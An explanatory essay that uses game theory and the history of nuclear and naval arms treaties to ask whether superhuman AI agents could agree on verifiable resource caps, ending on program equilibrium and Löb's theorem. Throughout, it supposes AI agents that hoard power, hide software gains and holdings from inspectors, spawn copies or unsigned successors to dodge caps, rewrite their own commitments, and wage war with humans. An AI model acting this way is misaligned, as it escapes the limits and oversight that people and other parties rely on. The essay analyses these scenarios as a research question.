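# Verifiable Arms-Limitation Agreements Among Advanced AI Agents

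## Why AI agents might limit their resources, and what a checkable limit consists of

In an arms-limitation agreement, rivals accept an upper limit on the means they could use against one another. States have made such agreements over battleships, missiles and nuclear warheads. A newer question is whether superhuman agents could do the same. These agents are AI systems that pursue goals and outperform humans at planning, research and strategy. Their agreement would limit resources, meaning anything that adds to an agent's power to act, such as computing hardware, energy, materials, factories, money and running copies of the agent itself. A cap is the agreed upper limit on a particular resource. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether each party keeps to the agreement.

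No verifiable arms-limitation agreement between AI agents exists. Arguments about whether one is possible draw on theory, the record of treaties between states, proposals for verifying AI agreements between states, and experiments with present AI agents. The reasons agents might want a cap come from theory, and knowledge of what it takes to check one comes mostly from treaties. Neither is direct evidence of how superhuman agents would behave.

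### Why a small goal can lead to large holdings

An agent that wants as much as possible of something has no reason to stop acquiring resources unless stopping secures peace. A bounded goal is one that limited resources can fully satisfy. For example, an agent whose only goal is to keep one archive of scientific records intact for a thousand years needs storage, electricity, spare parts and a workshop, but a second archive is worth nothing to it.

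The archive-keeper may still gather far more resources than it needs to maintain the archive. Writers on AI risk use the term instrumental convergence for the observation that power and resources help with almost any goal. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives this as one reason to expect conflict between AI systems and humans, whatever the systems want. The argument needs a further step for a bounded goal like the archive-keeper's, because a surplus has no use in itself. Other agents could use their resources to seize the archive's power supply or destroy the archive, so the amount the archive-keeper needs depends on how much they have.

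As an illustration, suppose two such agents each need 10 units of resources for their goals, and half a unit of defence neutralises one unit held by the other. If each knows exactly what the other holds, both can stop at 20, with 10 for the goal and 10 for defence against the other's 20. If neither can see the other's stock and each plans for 1.8 times the true figure to be safe, they stop at 100 apiece, and 90 of those units are for defence. If each plans for twice the true figure, they never stop. In general, if each agent needs *g* units for its goals and *k* units of defence per unit of threat, and overestimates the other's holdings by a factor of *u*, holdings settle at *g*/(1 − *ku*) when *ku* is below 1 and grow without limit otherwise.

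Both factors have counterparts in the study of war. The factor *k* corresponds to a theory set out in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on why great powers negotiate limits. The theory is that where attack takes few resources and defence takes many, weapons that a state buys for protection threaten its neighbours and set off arms races. The essay also reports that some critics doubt weapons divide neatly into offensive and defensive ones. The factor *u* corresponds to what Perkovich, in *No Losers*, a paper on the future of nuclear arms control, calls worst-case thinking. He sees the United States, China and Russia leaning towards it when no mutual restraint holds them back. Verification would mainly affect *u*. In the example, reliable knowledge of the other's stock is worth 80 units to each agent.

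Even with perfect knowledge, an agent that wants to be as certain as possible that its archive will last would keep accumulating resources. However peaceful its neighbours are, it can always use another unit to make failure slightly less likely. No amount of resources fully satisfies this goal, although it looks bounded. A cap can still bind such an agent, but only as a concession it makes in exchange for peace.

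### The security dilemma as two games

Political scientists use the term security dilemma for a situation in which what one party does for its own safety makes another less safe, so both arm. In a simple game-theoretic model, agents A and B each choose whether to cap their resources or build past the cap, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

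| | B caps | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one more point by building than by capping, whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B caps, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had capped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a common model of arms races. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, distinguishes two motives in games of this type. Greed is the gain from building against a partner that caps (here 4 − 3). Fear is the loss a party avoids by building against a partner that builds (here 1 − 0).

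Now change one number, so that the lone builder gets 2 instead of 4.

| | B caps | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed is now negative (2 − 3), and fear is unchanged. Building is still the better reply to a builder, but capping is now the better reply to a capper, so A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to cap. If A puts that probability at *p*, capping yields 3*p* on average and building yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should cap if *p* exceeds one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A needs more trust in B when capping alone would do A more harm. If the lone capper's payoff is −8, say because its rival can destroy it, A should cap only if *p* exceeds nine tenths. In the first game no amount of trust is enough, because building yields one point more than capping at every value of *p*.

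Agents that want only safety are more likely to be in the second game. Such an agent gains nothing from being far stronger than a rival that has capped, and building uses up resources and frightens the rival. But if the agent could end all danger by permanently overpowering its rival, it might prefer that to a cap it has to monitor forever. Building while the rival caps would then be worth 4 to it again, even though its goal is bounded.

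Neither agent can tell from outside which table describes the other. An agent that builds may be greedy, or it may be a stag hunter that puts *p* below one half. An agent that caps may be content, or it may be waiting for a better moment to build. Statements help little, since a greedy agent has good reason to say it wants only safety. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if both sides built up their strategic weapons they would incur "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". As Perkovich recounts, the letter started the process that led to the first treaties limiting the two countries' strategic weapons. But Johnson was saying only that both sides do better if both cap than if both build (3 rather than 1), which is true in both tables. Kosygin could not learn from the letter what the United States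 would have done with a lead.

Agents that do not know which game they are in need an agreement that would hold in either. In the stag hunt, evidence that the other side caps is enough, because it raises *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence helps only if an agent that discovers the other building responds quickly enough to deny it the payoff of 4.

### Why rational parties fail to settle

The tables leave out bargaining. Real rivals can talk, and since fighting and racing both waste resources, there should be some division that both sides prefer to either. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation of why rivals may still fail to agree on it, and both Clifton and Goldstein build on his work.

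Goldstein sets out the bargaining model with a pot of resources worth 1. Let *w* be A's chance of winning a war and *d* the share of the pot that the war destroys. A can expect *w*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*). The range of splits that both prefer to war has width *d*. For example, with even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each expects 0.4 from war, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

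Private information can leave no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Each party knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If both put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no split of a pot worth 1 can give both that much. A second obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when both sides know everything about the present. Fearon also listed stakes that the parties cannot divide, but Clifton, following the political scientist Robert Powell, gives that cause less weight. Parties that agree on the odds could let a simulated war, run on a simulator they both trust, decide who gets the whole prize, and so avoid the losses of a real war.

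Goldstein applies the two causes to a possible war between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and he thinks both would be unusually strong. On information, he points out that benchmark scores do not convert into odds of victory, that humans and AIs have never fought a war, that AI systems are hard to interpret, and that the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same data. This uncertainty makes bluffing more effective. On commitment, he points to rapid shifts of power and a shortage of focal points, which are conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the threshold of nuclear use, where each side expects the other to stop. The two sides may be unable to agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, for example, because an AI system may have none. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth.

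Only part of this applies to AI agents that face each other. Two agents that both run on chips in data centres have plenty of shared reference points, and a limit stated in chips could be as conspicuous to both as a coastline is to two armies. If they came out of similar training, they may also weigh evidence alike and decide at similar speeds. But there has still been no previous war between such agents, and it is still difficult to measure what a system can do. Goldstein's model also leaves out parties that are far stronger than their opponents, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap widens. A pact between agents therefore assumes that each could seriously hurt the others.

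Clifton expects advanced AI systems to differ from states in their ability to make commitments, because they may be able to verify parts of one another's internal workings. This could let them make some credible promises that no government could. The theory of program equilibrium, which studies programs that can read each other before they act, developed around this possibility.

### New START as a working example

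In April 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that entered into force on 5 February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

To check these limits, the parties exchanged data twice a year on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons. Between exchanges they sent each other 43 types of notification, according to the U.S. State Department. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten at sites with deployed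 weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At sites with deployed weapons, inspectors chose a missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry a single warhead. The hosts could cover the cones as long as inspectors could still count them. Each country also watched the other with its own reconnaissance satellites.

Verification failed well before the treaty ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) instead dates the end of Russian cooperation with inspections to 2023. In February of that year, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The United States responded by withholding its half-yearly data, notifications and missile-test data and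 by suspending inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Both governments said they still kept to the treaty's limits. For three years, the cap remained in place without the treaty's verification, and each side relied on little more than its own satellites and the other's word.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed in September 2025 that both sides observe its central limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond. For the first time in more than half a century, no binding cap applied to the two largest nuclear arsenals.

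Nothing has replaced it. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that both countries saw the need to start talks quickly. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement laid out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and gave no time frame, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A day later the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to speak of a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The following week the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way consultations were planned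 yet, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). Washington and Moscow still carry out risk-reduction measures from the cold war. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a voluntary three-way limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China might accept because it is unlikely to reach that number, but warns that such a limit could become unstable without formal verification.

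### Correct declarations and complete ones

Inspections under New START were much better at checking whether a declaration was correct, meaning that everything in it was true, than whether it was complete, meaning that nothing that belonged in it was missing. Inspectors tested correctness when they chose a missile at a declared base and compared its warheads with the list. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes inspections as a means to confirm the information in the data exchanges. Such inspections would not reveal a missile in a shed that appeared on no list. Inspectors can check correctness by sampling from a finite list, but completeness depends on what is everywhere else. Finding one hidden missile would show that a declaration is incomplete, but finding any number of empty sheds would not prove it complete.

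The negotiators dealt with completeness indirectly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview*, every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier so that it could be tracked from production through deployment to dismantlement. Non-deployed missiles had to stay at specified facilities. A missile without an identifier, or in the wrong place, would therefore have been evidence of a violation, whoever found it. The negotiators also made hidden missiles less useful by capping the launchers that could fire them and banning systems for rapid reloading. Where they saw no workable check, they did without one. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and it counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber could carry 16 to 20, because bombers normally carry no warheads and inspectors would have found nothing to count.

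AI agents' holdings can likewise be divided into declared holdings, which a party has reported, and undeclared holdings, which it has kept out of its report. Some of their resources, especially chips, are made in factories, as missiles are, but an agent can make another running copy of itself wherever it has a machine to run it.

### The parts of a verifiable limit

A verifiable limit starts with a definition of what counts, and the bomber rule shows how much that definition can depend on the available checks. A definition can also make a check unnecessary. New START banned converting missile-defence silos into launchers for offensive missiles, and the reverse, so neither side needed to look inside the other's defence silos.

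Inspectors would examine an AI agent's code, machines and holdings. Only machines and holdings have a counterpart in New START. Inspecting a missile does not reveal its intended target, but an agent's code might give evidence of its aims, provided that the code shown is the code that runs. Inspections also reveal information that would help in an attack, so the parties must protect some secrets, as New START did by allowing covers on re-entry vehicles.

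Evidence of a breach is useful only while there is time to act on it. The limit of 800 launchers was meant to keep either side from holding a large reserve that it could quickly arm, and a party had to give three months' notice before leaving the treaty. The last component is enforcement. No authority above the two governments could enforce the treaty, and when Russia stopped cooperating, the main American response within the treaty was to stop as well, which left both sides knowing less about each other.

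The security dilemma persists among AI agents, since a neighbour's resources are as dangerous to an agent that keeps an archive as they are to a state. But telling a frightened rival from a greedy one may be a different problem for them. Kosygin had to judge American intentions from Johnson's letter and the visible arsenal alone, while an AI agent might be able to show another agent the program that makes its decisions.

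## What a limit would count and whom it would bind

The parties must agree on a unit of measurement and on who is bound before anyone can check a cap. New START limited the number of warheads, missiles and launchers held by two governments. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the tonnage of warships held by five governments. Its history shows that the choice of unit can redirect an arms race.

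### Tonnage and what it left out

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The British Empire and the United States could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. Aircraft carriers had separate totals. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a navy could build as many of these as it liked. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of the American ships, recounts that the American delegation had also proposed a total for cruisers and destroyers. But Britain wanted 450,000 tons of cruisers to patrol its empire and offered the United States only 300,000, and the conference dropped the idea.

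Japanese naval planners wanted 70 per cent of American strength, but a ban on new American and British bases in much of the Pacific helped persuade them to accept 60. The parties needed this second limit because a fleet is weaker far from its bases, and tonnage does not reflect that.

The Washington Naval Treaty's cap on battleships held for more than a decade. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. Navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton maximum because none wanted a weaker ship than its rivals could build. The blog therefore calls the treaty's ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction. That seems too harsh, since a cruiser could not do the work of a battleship. How much a cap achieves depends partly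 on how well uncounted weapons can replace the counted ones.

The 1930 London Naval Treaty also limited total cruiser tonnage. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists the limits as 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 143,500 of light ones for the United States, 146,800 and 192,200 for Britain, and 108,400 and 100,450 for Japan. Each cruiser now counted against a total, so understating a ship's weight left a navy more tonnage for others. Japan declared its four Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons each, but they displaced about 11,000. The understatement came to some 10,000 tons in all, more than the declared weight of one ship. Italy's Zara-class cruisers broke the 10,000-ton limit on individual ships.

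Even navies that reported tonnage honestly needed a shared definition of it. The treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* defines a submarine's tonnage as its weight when manned and equipped for sea, with ammunition and food on board but without fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast. It also defines a ton as 2,240 pounds. Since fuel did not count, a navy could add range while using little of its tonnage allowance.

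The naval treaties gave no party a right to inspect another's ships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of which technologies states have managed to limit, points out that governments relied on their intelligence services. Large guns, heavy armour and advanced engines made a warship easy to tell from a merchant ship. But agents in a foreign port could not weigh a cruiser, so a false tonnage figure was much harder to expose than a hidden battleship.

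Military strength depends on many things and a cap covers a few of them, so the parties put the effort they save into the rest. A good unit for a cap therefore has to track what rivals fear, and another party has to be able to measure it without relying on the owner's reports.

### Candidate units for AI agents

For AI agents, at least six units are possible.

| Unit | What it measures | How to measure it | What it misses |
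|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number of processors of listed types | Count them and read their serial numbers | Differences in speed, and processors not on the list |
| Operations per second | Rated speed of the hardware | Add up the rated speeds of the chips | Better software, and the links between chips |
| Energy use | Power that the machines draw | Meter the supply or measure waste heat | Chips that do more work per watt, and what the power is for |
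| Mass | Quantity of matter held | Weigh it or estimate it from volume | What the matter can do |
| Money | Purchasing power | Audit accounts and value assets | Whatever an agent makes for itself |
| Running copies | Instances of the agent at work | Read the logs of every machine | How fast and how capable each copy is |

The most detailed proposals for limits on AI are for agreements between states, and nearly all of them count computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training, the computation through which an AI system acquires its abilities. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent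 of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals that give specific figures. The strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure as a precaution because, they concede, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

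Checking a limit on total operations requires a record of what the machines have done, while checking a limit on operations per second requires only an inventory of them. Sixteen H100s, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about a week at full speed to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Superhuman agents would have finished their initial training before they signed anything, but they would still need computing power to act, so caps on the rate of computing suit them better than caps on training totals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme mainly prevents training and that controls on running systems would have to be more invasive.

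A limit on chips has to define which chips count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adopt the criteria of American export controls, which look at total performance, performance density and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres. The American government has already had to revise those criteria. If someone found a way to pool gaming cards for serious AI work, the definition would have to cover consumer machines as well. A state could also evade a limit that applied to each site separately. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state hides a run that needs 100,000 H100s by spreading it over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They think a state would accept a 30 per cent cost penalty to do that, so a cap has to apply to all of an agent's machines combined.

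Running copies are the closest thing an AI agent has to soldiers, but they are a poor unit for a limit. An agent with a hundred copies at normal speed can do as much work as one with ten copies at ten times the speed, yet a cap on copies would count the first as ten times larger. Copies are also hard to count. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring them requires knowing every machine on which they run, and suggest keeping the system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, inside a few secured sites. An agent whose weights have already spread could not offer that assurance.

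Money works as a unit only where agents buy things. An agent that owns mines, power stations and chip factories could grow without paying anyone. Mass has the advantage that a ton stays the same however much technology improves. It might suit steel, fuel or spacecraft, where bulk matters, but a ton of chips would count the same as a ton of gravel.

A workable treaty would probably cap operations per second, use power consumption as a cross-check, and set separate limits on factories and materials. Each added limit would prevent one kind of substitution, as the London quotas did by limiting cruisers, and would give inspectors one more thing to measure.

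### How software erodes a hardware cap

None of these units accounts for improvements in software. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability fall by a factor of 3 each year. If the same gain applied to everything an agent does with its chips, a fixed stock of chips would do 27 times as much work after three years, or 216 times as much if the yearly factor were 6.

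Caps set in dollars or watts loosen faster because hardware improves too. Scher and Thiergart give growth rates of about 1.3 times a year for computing per dollar and 1.6 times for computing per watt. Multiplying each rate by the software gain gives the following growth in work for an agent that keeps replacing its chips under a fixed cap.

| Fixed cap on | Work after three years, software gain of 3× a year | Work after three years, software gain of 6× a year |
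|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 27× | 216× |
| Money spent on hardware | 59× | 475× |
| Power | 111× | 885× |

The figure of 3 is an average of past progress in training, and nobody has measured an equivalent for the work of superhuman agents. The average also hides sudden jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues quote, the transformer, the design behind most large language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Scher and Thiergart add that AI systems may take over much of this research, which would speed it up. Small errors in the annual rate also compound. Over three years, an annual factor of 2 gives 8 times the work, while a factor of 3 gives 27 times. The parties would therefore sign a cap without knowing, to within a factor of 20 or more, how much work it would permit by the time they reviewed it.

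Erosion doesn't upset the balance between two agents if their software improves at the same pace. But an efficient algorithm is easy to keep secret, so one agent can pull ahead without the other knowing. Suppose A and B start with equally efficient software and each hold exactly the permitted number of chips. If A's software improves sixfold each year and B's threefold, A will do twice as much work as B after one year and eight times as much after three, even though inspectors would have found equal hardware on every visit.

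One remedy is to lower the cap on a schedule. If a cap loses a factor of 3 in effectiveness each year, it would have to shrink by the same factor to keep an agent's ability constant. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites would fall to about five after one year and 0.6 of a chip after three. Koopmanschap and Barten find that enforcement weakens as the threshold falls, because more actors can reach it and hidden sites become harder to find.

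Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough to monitor through intelligence services and interviews. Such monitoring would not work on a superhuman agent that does its research by thinking. It employs no researchers who might talk, so only examining its code or computations could show what it was working on. Agents could also promise to share every improvement, which would preserve the balance between them, but they would still need a way to tell whether a partner was holding one back.

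### Limits on stock, growth and the capacity to grow

The Washington treaty limited stock through tonnage totals and growth through a ten-year pause in building capital ships. It did not limit shipyards, so each power kept its capacity to start building again.

A cap on stock requires a complete inventory, including anything a party has hidden. A cap on growth is easier to check, because inspectors only have to watch what comes in. Chips suit this approach for now because so few companies can supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, TSMC, fabricates almost all the advanced logic. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total, so the fact that new chips will soon outnumber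 old ones doesn't justify watching only the new ones.

Growth caps also favour whoever is ahead. If one agent holds 100 units, another holds 50, and the treaty lets both grow by 10 per cent a year, they hold about 195 and 97 after seven years. The ratio is still two to one, but the lead has grown from 50 units to 97. An agent that fears its rival's total may not accept such a cap.

Production capacity matters because two parties with equal stocks may be far from equal a few months after the treaty collapses. Suppose A and B each hold 100 units, and A's factories can add 5 a month while B's can add 50. Three months after both stop complying, A holds 115 and B holds 250. Scher and colleagues discuss a stricter version of their plan that would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer a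 more permissive deal because the stricter one would cost the world the chips' peaceful uses.

Superhuman agents might shorten that decade. Scher and Thiergart warn that such systems could find new ways to make advanced chips and bypass monitoring of the existing supply chain. A general-purpose factory that can produce more factories would be especially hard to classify, since its output in any month is a poor measure of its capacity.

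### Civilian and military uses

The parties to a limit also have to define which uses of a technology it covers. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that how much trouble this causes depends on two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity, which depends partly on the object's physical form and how quickly its owner could convert it. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When distinguishability is low, the parties need more inspection. When integration is high, inspection is more dangerous because inspectors will see things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

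They assessed 24 weapon technologies on both variables and compared the results with the record of negotiations. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since one plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, but the technology is isolated from most other activity. Intrusive inspections therefore revealed little about states' other forces, and states accepted them. Warships are easy to distinguish from civilian ships and are widely integrated with other activity, so governments could rely on intelligence gathered from outside.

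Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and its military missiles. The United States demanded inspections of both as part of a freeze on missiles, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites, and the Americans dropped the demand. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. The superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, but three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

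Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". They place drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this zone. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. They expect AI to be in the dead zone too and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable.

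That prediction is an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors and other components out of their cases because a component is not a weapon by itself. They say that most of the technologies they excluded would have scored badly on both variables and that states have never agreed to limit them, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. The history therefore includes no serious attempt to cap general-purpose computing that failed for the reasons they give. Those reasons still apply to a treaty that forbids only military computing, because a chip used to design a vaccine looks the same as one used to plan an attack, and computing is used in nearly everything.

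Under a cap on total computing, inspectors would have to recognise chips but not determine whether their use was peaceful or military. The cap would also restrict peaceful work, which is a serious drawback for states. It may be a minor one for an agent with a bounded goal, such as the archive-keeper, which needs only a limited amount of computing to preserve its records. The problem of integration remains and may be worse than for states, because an agent thinks on the machines it would have to open to inspection.

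Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour where limits on capability cannot work, so that parties watch for forbidden acts instead of forbidden capabilities. They accept that parties could then respond only after the damage was done. Few superhuman agents would be content with that, since one attack might decide the conflict.

### Copies, successors, proxies and newcomers

An AI agent could make it unclear whom a treaty binds by copying itself at will. States rarely change identity during a treaty, but when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months after signing START I, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, the United States needed a separate protocol to bring in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

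If the cap is 100 units per agent, an agent that holds 100 can start a copy, call it a separate party and claim another 100. The treaty would need a clause requiring an agent and its copies to share one allowance. The parties could check this without deciding whether two copies are the same agent. They would register every machine above a certain size to a named signatory, much as New START gave each missile an identifier. Any such machine left unregistered would be a violation, whichever agent was running on it, though the method would work only for machines that inspectors could find.

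An agent might also build a successor of a different design that has not signed the treaty. (A joint successor, built by several agents together, is more a way of enforcing a deal than of escaping one.) The treaty could hold the builder liable for the successor's actions until the successor joins, and could require the builder to announce any large training run in advance. Monitors could check these announcements as long as training needs a great deal of computing, but efficiency gains reduce that need. Scher and Thiergart discuss designing AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for present systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

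A related problem is that an agent may stop caring about its promises if it rewrites the part of itself responsible for keeping them. A new government, by contrast, inherits its predecessor's treaties and usually its officials, archives and courts. An agreement could require notice and a new inspection before any such change takes effect, but the other parties could check compliance only if they could read the agent's code and confirm that it was the code in use.

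The Washington treaty had rules against proxies. Parties could not sell or give warships to foreign navies, or build ships for outsiders above the treaty's size limits. AI agents would need similar bans on transferring chips and factories to non-parties, and inspectors could check compliance by tracking serial numbers. Resources that an agent controls through others are harder to check. A company that follows an agent's advice, or a person it has persuaded, may have no contract with the agent and receive no payment from it. An AI treaty could count such holdings, but proving control would often be impossible.

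A limit does not bind newcomers who have not agreed to it. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany, which was outside the Washington treaty, build beyond the limits imposed on it after the First World War. When Britain objected that France was building new battleships beyond its own treaty allowance, France pointed to that agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would take a couple of years. They propose enforcing it through export controls and sanctions, with disruption of a dangerous project as the last resort.

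Agents could agree not to supply outsiders, and monitors could check compliance by tracking the chip supply. The agents could also agree to raise their caps when an outsider passes some threshold. But the outsider has accepted no inspections, so the parties might disagree about its size. A party could even build the outsider in secret and then claim the higher cap.

As under the naval treaties, a limit would push competition into resources it does not count. This would probably happen faster between AI agents, because they can improve software without building anything physical. A cap on all computing would avoid the dual-use problem of telling military machines from civilian ones, but inspectors would have to examine the machines that the agents themselves run on. Deciding who is bound would be a much larger problem than it was for states, where it arose mainly when a state broke up or stayed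 outside a treaty. Of the clauses needed to address this problem, those on machines and transfers look checkable, while checking those on successors and self-alteration depends on whether one agent can learn anything reliable from another's code.

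## Agreements that depend on reading the other agent's code

Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied players who can read each other's programs. The usual model starts with an ordinary game, such as the choice between capping arms and building more. Each player submits a program, each program receives the full text of the other as input, and the two outputs determine the result. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of such programs in which neither player can gain by changing only its own program. An AI agent that can rewrite itself is both player and program. The model assumes that the text each program receives is the code the other actually runs, which inspectors would have to verify separately.

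### Cooperating only with a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, two agents that can't read each other's code both build and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each by capping. Suppose instead that both submit a program that compares the other program's text with its own, caps if the texts are identical and builds if they differ. The texts match, so both cap and get 3. If A's owner swaps in any other program, the texts no longer match, so B builds and A gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by swapping, even though the game is played only once and nobody punishes a cheat afterwards.

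The same device can sustain many other bargains. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's result that a program equilibrium can produce any average payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each gets at least what it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. In this game that guaranteed payoff is 1. Mutual capping meets this condition, and so does a deal in which B always caps and A builds half the time, which gives A an average of 3.5 and B 1.5. The agents can make a bargain hold by reading each other's code, but they still have to agree on which bargain to adopt.

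The copy-checking program is also brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that one irrelevant change defeats it. If B's programmer adds a comment, which the computer ignores, the two programs still work the same way, but their texts differ, so both build and each gets 1. The same happens if one programmer writes in Python and the other in C++. Rival AI agents would differ by far more than a comment. The archive-keeper could not adopt the full text of an agent with another goal without giving up the archive.

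### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program judges the other program by what it does, however it is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cap, caps if it finds one, and otherwise builds. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this rule "defect unless proof of cooperation". The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in which statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers. No opponent can exploit such a program by building while it caps, because it caps only when it has a proof that the other side will cap, and only true statements can be proved in a sound system.

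When two of these programs meet, both cap, as long as they can search far enough. This is much less obvious, because A caps only if it finds a proof that B will cap, and B caps only if it finds a proof that A will, so each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and at first every one of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument. The usual guess was that both searches would run out and both programs would build.

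The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Critch illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof seems harmless, but a system that could prove this claim could also prove the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

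When both programs are proof-seeking, the conditional claim is provable because the programs make it true. Let P be the statement "A and B both cap".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then there is also a proof that B caps, since that is half of P.
2. A caps whenever there is a proof that B caps, so A caps.
3. By the same reasoning with the names exchanged, B caps. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the text of the two programs, so a logician could write them out as a formal proof of "if P has a proof, then P is true".
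5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. Each program finds a proof that the other will cap, and both cap.

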